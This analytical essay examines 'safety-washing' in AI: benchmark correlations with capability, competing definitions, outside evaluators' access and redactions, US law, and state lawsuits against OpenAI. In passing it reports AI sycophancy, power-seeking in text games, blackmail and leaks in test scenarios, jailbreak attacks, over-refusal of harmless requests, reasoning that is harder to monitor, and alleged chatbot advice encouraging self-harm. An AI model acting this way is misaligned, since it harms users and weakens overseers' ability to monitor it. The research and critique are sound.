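The 40% cutoff is imprecise. Even if the 26 models were a random sample, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. They weren't a random sample, since eight were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The method can separate a benchmark at 80% from one at −60%, but benchmarks measured at 33% and 46% may not differ in their true correlations.

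### What they found in 2024

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues arranged every score so that higher meant safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| What the benchmarks are supposed to test | Above 40% | From −40% to 40% | Below −40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | | |
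| Machine ethics | ETHICS 82.2% | | MACHIAVELLI −49.9%, sycophancy −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ Disambiguated 76.8%, Winogender 75.6% | Discrim-Eval 33.2%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, BBQ Ambiguous −37.3% | |
| Truthfulness and hallucination | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) 81.2%, HaluEval 56.7% | | |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY 88.8%, GPQA 77.7% | | |
| Calibration | Brier score 95.5% | RMS calibration error 20.1% | |
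| Resistance to attack (language) | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5%, AdvGLUE++ 45.8% | GCG −28.4%, human-written jailbreaks −31.4% | TAP −42.8% |
| Resistance to attack (images) | ImageNet-A 97.9% | | PGD −41.8% |
| Withholding weapons knowledge | | | WMDP −81.1% to −87.5% |
| Following strict instructions | IFEval 57.8%, RuLES (basic) 41.6% | RuLES with harmless prompts 23.5%, RuLES with hostile prompts 16.1% | |

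(For calibration and images, the comparison is with accuracy instead of the capabilities score.)

Chatbot Arena ranks models by which of two anonymous answers users prefer, and people tend to prefer answers from smarter models. ETHICS tests whether a model recognizes everyday moral norms, which is partly a matter of knowledge. MACHIAVELLI tests how a model behaves in text adventures where it can seek power, and the sycophancy test checks whether it repeats the user's opinion. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of moral behaviour, but warn against relying on this distinction without measurements to support it.

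A safety benchmark's correlation with general capabilities can depend as much on the scoring method as on the subject. Calibration means having the right amount of confidence in one's answers. RMS calibration error measures only this, whereas the Brier score also improves with accuracy. TruthfulQA's correlation fell from 81.2% to 32.8% when chat models wrote their own answers and a judge graded only whether they were true. A model can do well on that version by saying "I have no comment". When the judge also required the answers to be informative, the correlation was 72.9%.

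The results don't look self-serving. Hendrycks, the senior author, helped create both ETHICS and ImageNet-A, which had some of the highest correlations, and MACHIAVELLI and WMDP, which had negative ones.

Ren and colleagues also describe a company using an unsuitable benchmark. The answers to BBQ Disambiguated's questions are in the text, and its creators included these questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported BBQ Disambiguated as a measure of safety for its Gemma models.

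Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero and measure nothing. A strongly negative correlation may just show that greater capability makes a problem worse, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the test measures that problem well.

### Later models

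Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks after checking for unreliable rankings. Their results partly support the 2024 paper. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative. The main findings held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after.

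One of their examples is the accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models. It correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. In a typical question, two friends, a man and a woman, go to the gym, and the model has to say which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick the man because it is sexist or because it reasons badly.

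Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. Models that did well on them tended to do badly on tests of whether they help with harmless requests. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks graded by another language model tended to resemble each other, whatever they were supposed to measure. Some safety tests may therefore look independent of capability partly because of their grading method.

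In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation between safety benchmarks for AI agents and general capability depends heavily on the scoring and the choice of models. In R-Judge, one of these benchmarks, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. R-Judge's correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when they gave safe and unsafe records equal weight, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe ones. For the first nine models they tried, the correlation using only safe records had been 0.85.

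Wang and colleagues also tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse among the first 21 they tested (−0.44), but the relationship was much weaker once they had tested 40 (−0.16), and the change could be due to chance. They ran each model once per benchmark and call their analyses exploratory. They treated GPQA, one of the two scalable-oversight tests in the 2024 table, as a measure of knowledge.

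### What a correlation leaves out

A property can improve as models become more capable and still matter for safety. If a larger medical model recommends the wrong dose once in 1,000 cases instead of four times, patients are better off, even if the developer was only trying to build a smarter model. The developer would be wrong to credit its safety team, but it could truthfully say that the model makes fewer mistakes.

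The forum post's answer is that problems which shrink as models improve will matter less over time, so safety researchers should work on other problems. This is sensible advice about where to spend money, though a problem that scaling will solve in five years can hurt many people before then. The advice also doesn't make the improvement in dosing less real.

However, fewer dosing errors don't show that the model is safer overall. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models also had more knowledge of weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point, noting that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't.

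A correlation across models also doesn't show what a particular technique did. Researchers can test that by training the same model with and without the technique. If the technique raises the model's TruthfulQA score from 60 to 70 and leaves its capabilities score unchanged, capability doesn't explain the gain, even though TruthfulQA has an 81.2% correlation with capabilities across models.

Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can work, and say the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers use it this way. But they consider a norm of doing so too weak to rely on. Early studies of how well image models handle distorted pictures controlled for general capability, but later studies moved away from this. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers have a strong incentive to raise their scores by whatever means is easiest. That is a good reason to design better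 benchmarks, but it doesn't count against a study that did hold the model constant.

A commenter on the forum post pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable, but their developers may also have done more safety work on them, which could produce a correlation by itself. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their newest models, WMDP's correlation could become positive without any change to the benchmark. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received a lot of safety training.

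One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and might not persist in later models. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow. They are useful for that and for warning that a test may be flawed, but they can't show that a given piece of work was safety-washing.

### Effects known late

One objection to the risk-based definition, whatever benchmarks critics use, is that effects can take years to appear. A method for controlling models much smarter than people may not get a real test for a decade, but an investor or regulator has to decide long before then whether to trust the company behind it.

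If effect defines safety-washing, whether a piece of work qualifies can also change over time. According to the forum post, TruthfulQA correlated less with scale among weaker models than it did by 2024. A researcher could therefore have chosen it for good reasons and, a few years later, appeared to be relabelling capability gains as safety progress.

Defenders of an effect-based definition can reply that people should judge a project by its expected effect, given the evidence they have, and revise that judgment later, much as drug regulators approve a medicine and withdraw it if it proves harmful. A project with a one-in-ten chance of preventing 1,000 harms would prevent 100 on average, so it would be worthwhile safety work even if it failed. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the definition depend on what people knew as well as on what happened.

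### The choice of baseline

A claim that work reduced risk needs a baseline. In the "40% safer" example, harmful answers fell from 10% to 6% of requests. Even if this fall also occurred in ordinary use, different baselines would lead to different conclusions about the risk (the last three baselines are invented).

| Compared with | Harmful answers there | Effect of the new model, at 6% |
|---|---|---|
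| The developer's old model | 10% | 4 points lower |
| A typical model of the same capability | 7% | 1 point lower |
| The rival model customers would otherwise use | 5% | 1 point higher |
| No model at all | 0% | 6 points higher |

Measuring differential progress doesn't settle whether work is safety-washing, because critics still have to estimate how much a safety score would have risen from greater capability alone. If each point of capability usually adds 5 points on a safety test, a developer that gained 2 points in capability and 12 on the test made 2 points of differential progress. If the estimate from another set of models were 6, the same developer would have made none.

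The best reply is to state the baseline. Outsiders can check a claim such as "fewer harmful answers than our previous model", and critics who think another comparison matters more can say which one. The right baseline depends on the decision. A customer choosing between two models should compare them with each other, while a legislator considering a ban should also ask what would happen if neither were available.

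### Disagreement about what works

Experts also disagree about which research reduces risk. One example is scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't fully judge. Ren and colleagues conclude that many of its methods are repackaged ways of making models more capable. Supporters of scalable oversight think nobody could control superhuman systems without it. Under the risk-based definition, each side could accuse the other of safety-washing merely for having a different theory of what reduces risk.

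People also disagree about which risks count, so someone who uses "safety" only for extinction risk could accuse a researcher who prevents errors in medical AI of safety-washing.

This doesn't make every accusation a matter of opinion. Hardly anyone would defend a filter that blocks nothing, and measurement can narrow some disagreements. Before 2024, people could argue from intuition about whether common truthfulness tests measured more than accuracy, but Ren and colleagues then published figures they could use. Critics can also distinguish evidence that a method doesn't work from a lack of evidence that it does, for which "unproven" is the more accurate word.

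### Honest failures and lucky frauds

Research often fails. If ten teams try ten ways of detecting deception in AI models and only one works, the other nine have not directly reduced any risk. Calling all nine safety-washers would be strange, and it would give researchers who feared the label a reason to avoid difficult problems.

One reply is that "safety-washing" needn't imply blame, just as a doctor can call a drug ineffective without blaming the chemist who invented it. But most people hear "safety-washing" as an accusation, and "ineffective" already describes failed safety research without blame. Another reply is that failed work also teaches other researchers what to avoid. This would clear the nine teams, along with almost any other project that publishes its results.

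Defenders of an effect-based definition could apply the term "safety-washing" only to teams that claim success. This would exclude teams that report their failures, but critics would then be objecting to what a team told people, as they do under the belief-based definition.

The risk-based definition also excludes some frauds. Suppose a developer invents test results for a filter it never tested, and the filter happens to work. The developer has reduced risk, so by this definition it hasn't safety-washed, even though it lied to its customers about the evidence.

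### Judging by what people believe

The belief-based definition avoids several of these problems. A researcher could survey 200 customers a week after the "40% safer" announcement, ask how often they think the model gives harmful answers, and compare their guesses with independent tests. She could do this before anyone got hurt. The gap between the guesses and the test results would directly measure false reassurance. If a team had reported its failure clearly, the survey wouldn't count against it.

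It is harder to say how many people have to be wrong. If three of the 200 think "40% safer" means the model can't do any harm, they have probably misread the announcement. If 150 think so, the wording is a more likely cause. The Federal Trade Commission asks whether a claim is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, which also covers a false claim that few people saw.

People also get their beliefs about safety work from sources other than the researchers. A newspaper may report a cautious paper under the headline "AI now safe", and it would be unfair to blame the researchers unless they encouraged it. The definition must therefore be limited to false beliefs that the presentation itself tends to produce.

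Expert disagreement becomes a problem again when the belief is broad. Experts who disagree about the right approach to safety will also disagree about whether customers are wrong to think that a company "takes the right approach to safety", but they can still agree on whether customers are wrong to think that it tested a model for four weeks. This definition therefore works best for specific claims, and companies could make vaguer ones to avoid the charge of safety-washing.

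### The four developers

Suppose attackers reword their requests so often that the first three developers' changes prevent no real harm. The fourth developer's change does reduce harmful answers in ordinary use.

| Developer | No reduction in risk | No differential progress | People left with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-persuaded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken | Yes | Yes | Yes |
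| Dual-purpose | No | Depends on the baseline | No |

If critics compare the dual-purpose developer's model with the previous one, the developer avoids the charge of safety-washing as long as it has been open about its motives. If they demand differential progress, it has to show that the extra capability alone wouldn't have reduced harmful answers by as much. It could fail to show this even if it told its customers the truth.

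The other three developers are safety-washing on both definitions. Defining safety-washing by effect makes sense to a hospital that bought the model, because the danger is the same whichever developer sold it. But this definition is harsh on the mistaken developer, whose staff could have avoided the label only by guessing that rewording would defeat their test before anyone had shown that it could.

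## Judging the claim and how it was produced

Critics can rarely learn what an executive was thinking, and they may wait years to find out whether a safety method worked. Two other definitions of safety-washing avoid both problems. Under the claim-and-evidence definition, a developer is safety-washing if it claimed more than its evidence supported at the time. Under the skewed-incentives definition, safety work counts as safety-washing if the organization's financial and reputational interests explain it better than a neutral concern about risk does.

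### Claims that go beyond the evidence

The claim-and-evidence definition compares how safe a claim makes a model sound with how safe the developer's own evidence suggests it is. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its new model is safer than the old one at 50%. The model passes a fixed test that 80% of safer models but only 40% of others would pass, so the chance rises to 67%. It then fails a test with reworded requests that 20% of safer models and 80% of others would fail, so the chance falls to 33%. If the developer publishes only the first result, a reader who also started at 50% ends up at 67%, twice what the full evidence supports. The developer has overclaimed even if the model later proves safer.

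An overclaim can therefore be true. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. The report cited a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion partly because of later evidence, including its own tests.

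This doesn't quite show that Anthropic overclaimed, because a company may have better evidence than it publishes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests of how well models do AI research. A critic who has only the published version can say that it contains too little evidence, but can't conclude from this that Anthropic lacked the evidence to support its claim.

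The definition works better than the intention-based one when knowledge is spread across a company. The developer that promised four weeks of testing and allowed nine days had a report on the missing tests, so its announcement claimed more than its evidence supported, even though the communications staff hadn't read the report. Developers also can't avoid the charge of safety-washing by cancelling a test they expect to fail, since they would then have less evidence for their claim.

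It is harder to say how much evidence is enough. Every safety claim is an overclaim if critics demand proof that no existing method can supply, but if they accept whatever evidence is customary, they can miss overclaiming that is common across the industry. Vague claims can also fall outside this definition, as they can with the belief-based one.

### Work skewed by incentives

Habryka proposed the second definition in the August 2025 dispute over the Anthropic Fellows programme. The acquaintance of the papers' authors had asked whether by "safety-washing" he meant useless or harmful work by people who would have done better work outside the company. Habryka replied that he meant something slightly different, safety research that a company's incentives substantially skew. Either the researchers make errors that tend to benefit their employer, or the work as a whole looks more like a product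 of those incentives than of straightforward concern about risk. This could happen unconsciously, or be spread over many people. He added that it is generally hard to judge, because self-deception is deep-seated.

Researchers could look for the first kind of skew in a company's record of errors. The second kind is much looser and seems to cover too much, including the developer that openly fixed a security flaw because its customers asked it to. The definition is more plausible if it covers only work that a company presents as motivated by concern about risk, or work whose results the incentives have distorted.

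### Questions with answers

Nobody can observe "what best explains the work" directly, but outsiders can often find out how a company produced a particular claim.

The best evidence that a company would have published a bad result is a promise to publish that it made before it knew the result, or a record of publishing bad results from the same test. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which counts in OpenAI's favor on this question.

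It also matters who chose the test, and when. Suppose there is no real improvement, but each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of showing a convincing one. A developer who can choose among the tests after seeing the results has a 40% chance of finding at least one that shows an improvement (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If an outsider chose one test in advance, the chance that it would show an improvement would be 5%.

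Someone may also have had the power to stop or rewrite the report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what outside evaluators published. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators the previous month. Anthropic replied that the two people's account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but wasn't seeking approval over the full text.

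An evaluator that wants a company to invite it again can hold back in its report even if the company has no veto over it. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Few evaluators are this candid, and readers of other reports should probably assume that the evaluators had similar concerns.

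Evaluators may not have seen enough to find a problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time.

### METR inside Anthropic

An arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 changes some of the answers to these questions. Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether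 it thinks a redaction was justified, but not what was removed.

This is a large change from METR's first work with AI companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that the early work on GPT-4 and Claude was done under non-disclosure agreements and shouldn't be called an audit. Anthropic has kept more control over some other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier don't need approval, but see less than METR does.

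According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But Anthropic selected METR, and a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free, and it needs both for its research as well as its evaluations.

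METR's report of 5 November shows how much redactions can matter, although it came from an earlier project, not the new arrangement. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

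Both reasons could be sincere. Even so, METR published a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". An internal team might have reached the same conclusion, but readers would have had less reason to expect it to be published.

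### Two objections

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. But a claim's origin still affects how far people should trust it when they can't check it. In medicine, for example, industry-sponsored studies reach favorable conclusions more often than other studies do. Someone with the full data and the skill to analyse it can largely ignore who paid for a test. How a company produced a claim matters most when the company withholds the evidence and people have only a press release to rely on.

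The other objection is that "incentives explain it" can fit any outcome. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Dario Amodei answered a critic by listing decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei pointed out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. thezvi thinks none of the decisions was a nefarious scheme, though he believes other considerations forced several of them.

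The risk report that understated Anthropic's acceleration shows how easily a critic can find a motive for an error in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to look careful to regulators. If the report had exaggerated the acceleration instead, a critic could have said that Anthropic wanted to impress investors.

Critics can make an accusation of safety-washing testable by saying in advance what each explanation predicts. A critic might think it equally likely that incentives or concern about risk drive a company's testing. She expects a company driven by incentives to publish a bad result 10% of the time, and one driven by concern to do so 80% of the time. If the company publishes a bad result, she should lower the probability that incentives drive its testing to 11%. If she learns that it hid one, she should raise the probability to 82%.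 A critic who would call publishing the result publicity and hiding it a cover-up has made no prediction, so neither action can support the accusation.

### What the law requires

American law has no offence called safety-washing, but the rules that legislators and courts have set on when misleading statements are unlawful differ in how they treat the speaker's state of mind.

| Rule | What it forbids | State of mind required |
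|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Deceiving consumers | None |
| Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 10b-5 | Material misstatements in connection with buying or selling securities | Intent to deceive; appeals courts also accept recklessness |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(2) | Obtaining money or property through material misstatements when selling securities | Negligence is enough |
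| Securities Act, section 11 | Material misstatements in the registration document for a share sale | None for the company; directors can defend themselves by showing reasonable care |
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | None, but the law exempts a statement that was both reasonable and made in good faith |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | False or materially misleading statements in or about required safety documents | Knowledge |

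The Federal Trade Commission's policy on advertising comes closest to the claim-and-evidence definition. Under the written policy, in place since 1984, advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they make it. An advertiser without one breaks the law even if later evidence supports the claim, though the commission may consider that evidence when deciding whether to act. How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on factors including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider adequate. This sensibly avoids demanding either perfect proof or just what the industry is used to. By this standard, a hospital choosing a medical model would be entitled to more evidence than someone choosing a model to write poems.

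Securities law has separate rules for deceit and carelessness. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence isn't enough under Rule 10b-5, and in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the SEC doesn't have to prove intent under section 17(a)(2). A developer that believed its own exaggerated claim might therefore be liable under section 17(a)(2) but not under Rule 10b-5.

Under section 11, how a company formed an opinion can matter as much as whether the opinion was sincere. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court said that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An AI developer that writes "we believe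 our models are safe" in its registration statement, without mentioning that it skipped the main tests, might mislead investors in the same way.

California's exemption requires both good faith and reasonableness. The mistaken developer would probably qualify, but the self-persuaded developer probably would not, because they acted in good faith but had no reasonable excuse for dismissing the rewording results. But SB 53 is narrow. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A claim that a chatbot gives "40% fewer" harmful answers might not be about catastrophic risk at all. The law also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, which would be relevant to the company that tested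 for nine days. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

In 2026, New York amended the RAISE Act, which was due to take effect in January 2027, and modeled most of the new text on California's SB 53. The amended act appears to follow SB 53 on misleading statements too. If so, the state no longer has to prove that a developer knew its statement was false, and a developer can defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

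### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts over what it had told the public about ChatGPT's safety. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of breaking state consumer protection laws and allege that the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. No court has ruled on these allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another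 legal challenge* (2026).

According to Field (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks*, the states allege that OpenAI "knowingly misled" the public. They could win some of what they want without proving that anyone at OpenAI lied. Under Iowa's consumer fraud law, the state generally doesn't have to show intent to deceive, or knowledge that a claim was false, to get an injunction. Arizona can seek civil penalties for wilful violations, which under its law include cases where the company should have known that its conduct was of a forbidden kind.

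In *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, McLaughlin (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman Eric Porterfield said the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. He said it would keep adding safeguards, though no system could be perfect. OpenAI also claims that half of the teenagers who use ChatGPT for conversation take a break when it reminds them to. That is evidence for the reminders only if fewer than half would have stopped without one. If the cases reach trial, the courts will be able to compare OpenAI's statements with its internal test results, which outside critics have mostly been unable to do.

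### Every definition applied to the four developers

The knowing and self-persuaded developers both had the rewording results, so "40% safer" went beyond their evidence. Commercial interests shaped both announcements. The mistaken developer had followed accepted practice and would have made the same mistake even if it had nothing to gain. The dual-purpose developer's claim was true, but the claim-and-evidence definition also requires evidence about ordinary use. If the developer had only the fixed test, it was right by luck.

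The dual-purpose developer is the hardest to classify under the skewed-incentives definition, because both customers and anyone worried about safety wanted the change. In the table, as before, the first three developers' changes prevent no real harm.

| Definition | Knowing | Self-persuaded | Mistaken | Dual-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Intention or wilful ignorance | Yes | Usually no | No | No |
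| Intention, wilful ignorance or negligence | Yes | Probably yes | No | No |
| No reduction in risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No differential progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the baseline |
| People left with a false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claim beyond the evidence | Yes | Yes | No, by the standards of the time | No, if it had checked ordinary use |
| Skewed incentives | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the company presents commercial work as concern about risk |

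## Diluted vocabulary and complacent regulators

When people believe a misleading safety claim, the harm can reach well beyond the company's customers. Vaintrob listed four kinds in her 2023 post. People get confused about what matters, like someone who wants to protect the climate and concentrates on reusing hotel towels. They cause harm by accident, for instance by working for a company they would avoid if they knew more about it. They feel falsely secure and don't prepare for what could go wrong. And the company has less reason to reduce the harm it does, because it already has the public's approval.

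She wrote the list quickly and supported it with examples rather than data. Better evidence exists on parts of it. Philosophers have examined how the meaning of "AI safety" varies, and political scientists have tested whether voluntary measures by companies reduce people's support for laws.

### What "AI safety" covers

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found that researchers often define AI safety broadly but then treat it more narrowly. An influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and co-authors addressed "unintended and harmful behavior" in real-world AI systems of any kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, instead justified safety research by citing the danger that a future system's goals would conflict catastrophically with people's. Wikipedia's article combines the two, defining AI safety as preventing accidents,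 misuse and other harmful consequences, and adding that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

Other meanings of "safety" came from older professions. Social media companies had "trust and safety" departments to remove hate speech and abuse, and AI developers needed similar work done on their chatbots' output. Engineers had long used "safety" to mean preventing failures in machines such as aircraft, so an AI system that failed unpredictably also seemed to have a safety problem. A chatbot can now fail a safety test by insulting somebody, recommending the wrong dose of a medicine or explaining how to grow a pathogen.

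Some people who mainly feared extinction preferred "alignment", but developers also use that word for teaching a chatbot to be polite and follow instructions. Vaintrob suggested "existential safety". Others half-jokingly adopted "AI notkilleveryoneism", which companies are unlikely to want to use in marketing. Narrower terms don't prevent misleading claims, though. One commenter on Vaintrob's post accused the big developers of "existential safety washing", arguing that their teams working on extinction risk had placated people who should have opposed the companies.

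Governments have changed their vocabulary too. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the body would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that, under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the US government must replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and has 60 days to propose an official definition.

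That order could cause more confusion than any company's advertising. Thousands of people signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. An official who follows the new usage could misread it as a call to ban chatbots already on sale. This could happen without anyone exaggerating how safe anything was, so a muddled vocabulary isn't by itself evidence of safety-washing.

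### The case for a broad meaning

People who reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes sometimes complain that the broad meaning dilutes the term. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think researchers ought to use the broad meaning. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They judge a definition by how well it explains what existing safety projects have in common and by whether using it would help reduce harm.

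A definition limited to future catastrophes does badly on the first count. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on today's models, and methods for resisting attacks or interpreting models can help with many kinds of harm. The harms also share causes. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text they learned from contained both.

On the second count, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the label affects which projects get funded and which experts politicians consult. If "safety" means only catastrophe, a project that would prevent a great deal of ordinary harm loses out whatever its merits. Restricting the word to work that uses engineering methods would likewise exclude a philosopher studying whether AI systems might have reasons to seek power.

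Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe two papers that report similar experiments on current models. Both make the same experimental contribution, but only one includes a claim that its results will carry over to more powerful systems, so only that one counts as safety research on the narrow definition. This is a good objection, and it suggests an easy form of safety-washing, because an author can add a paragraph about future systems with almost no effort. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that developers could use the narrow meaning to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

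One worry is that the broad definition would draw attention away from catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on those risks would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they doubt that it would prevent the most. A researcher who thinks extinction is likely will disagree with them, but the dispute would then be about the size of the risk rather than the definition.

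A commenter on Vaintrob's post described a researcher who expects misaligned AI to do serious damage, for example through faulty weapons or medical diagnoses, but finds the arguments for extinction risk flimsy. This researcher works on dangers from existing systems and calls it AI safety. The commenter, who shared the researcher's view of the risks, thought it would be wrong to call this safety-washing because the researcher is literally making AI safer. Other researchers don't seem to have a better claim to the term.

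Under the broad definition, a developer can still truthfully say "we invest heavily in safety" while spending all the money on whichever harm is cheapest to reduce. The definition also depends on a project's aims, so a sincere project that achieves nothing counts as AI safety as much as a successful one. That is reasonable for deciding which researchers should meet at a conference, but it doesn't assure customers that the work reduces harm.

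### Misleading use and honest disagreement

In her reply, Vaintrob distinguished someone who works on reducing sexism in chatbots because sexism is bad from someone who does so because preventing a catastrophe seems too hard. The first person has a different view of what matters, but the second may cause confusion if he lets people think he is working on the problem they were worried about.

Outsiders can examine how a speaker uses the word "safety" without knowing the speaker's reasons. Suppose a developer spent $50 million on safety last year, counting research and testing. This year it also counts its content moderation department, which has cost $60 million a year all along, and announces that safety spending has more than doubled to $110 million. Content moderation may well count as safety work, but the announcement is still misleading because readers will think spending has risen when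 it hasn't.

The developer could have avoided this by publishing either the breakdown or last year's figure under the new definition. It should also apply the same definition when that is inconvenient. For example, if it counts content moderation in its safety budget, it should count content moderation failures as safety incidents.

### From a voluntary measure to a missing law

The false sense of security Vaintrob describes can also affect the law. When an industry announces a voluntary measure, voters and officials may conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem and push less hard for binding rules. Legislators with limited time may then turn to other issues.

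People can reasonably want a law less if a voluntary safety measure works, because the law would add little and cost money to enforce. They are complacent only if they overestimate the measure, as customers do when they trust a test that nearly every unsafe model passes.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of activists, companies and regulators, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Whether a delay is worth it depends on how much the voluntary measure achieves. Suppose an industry causes 100 harms a year, and a law would cut this to 40. Without a voluntary pledge, the law takes effect after two years, and there are 360 harms over six years. With a pledge that cuts harms to 80 a year, the law takes effect after five years, and the total is 440. If the pledge cut harms to 60 a year, the total would be 340, which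 is lower than without a pledge even though the law takes effect three years later.

### Experiments on private and public regulation

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary measures by companies reduce support for laws, using experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants said how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then read about a voluntary measure and answered again. Fairly modest measures made all three groups less likely to want the strict rules, especially when every company in the industry took part.

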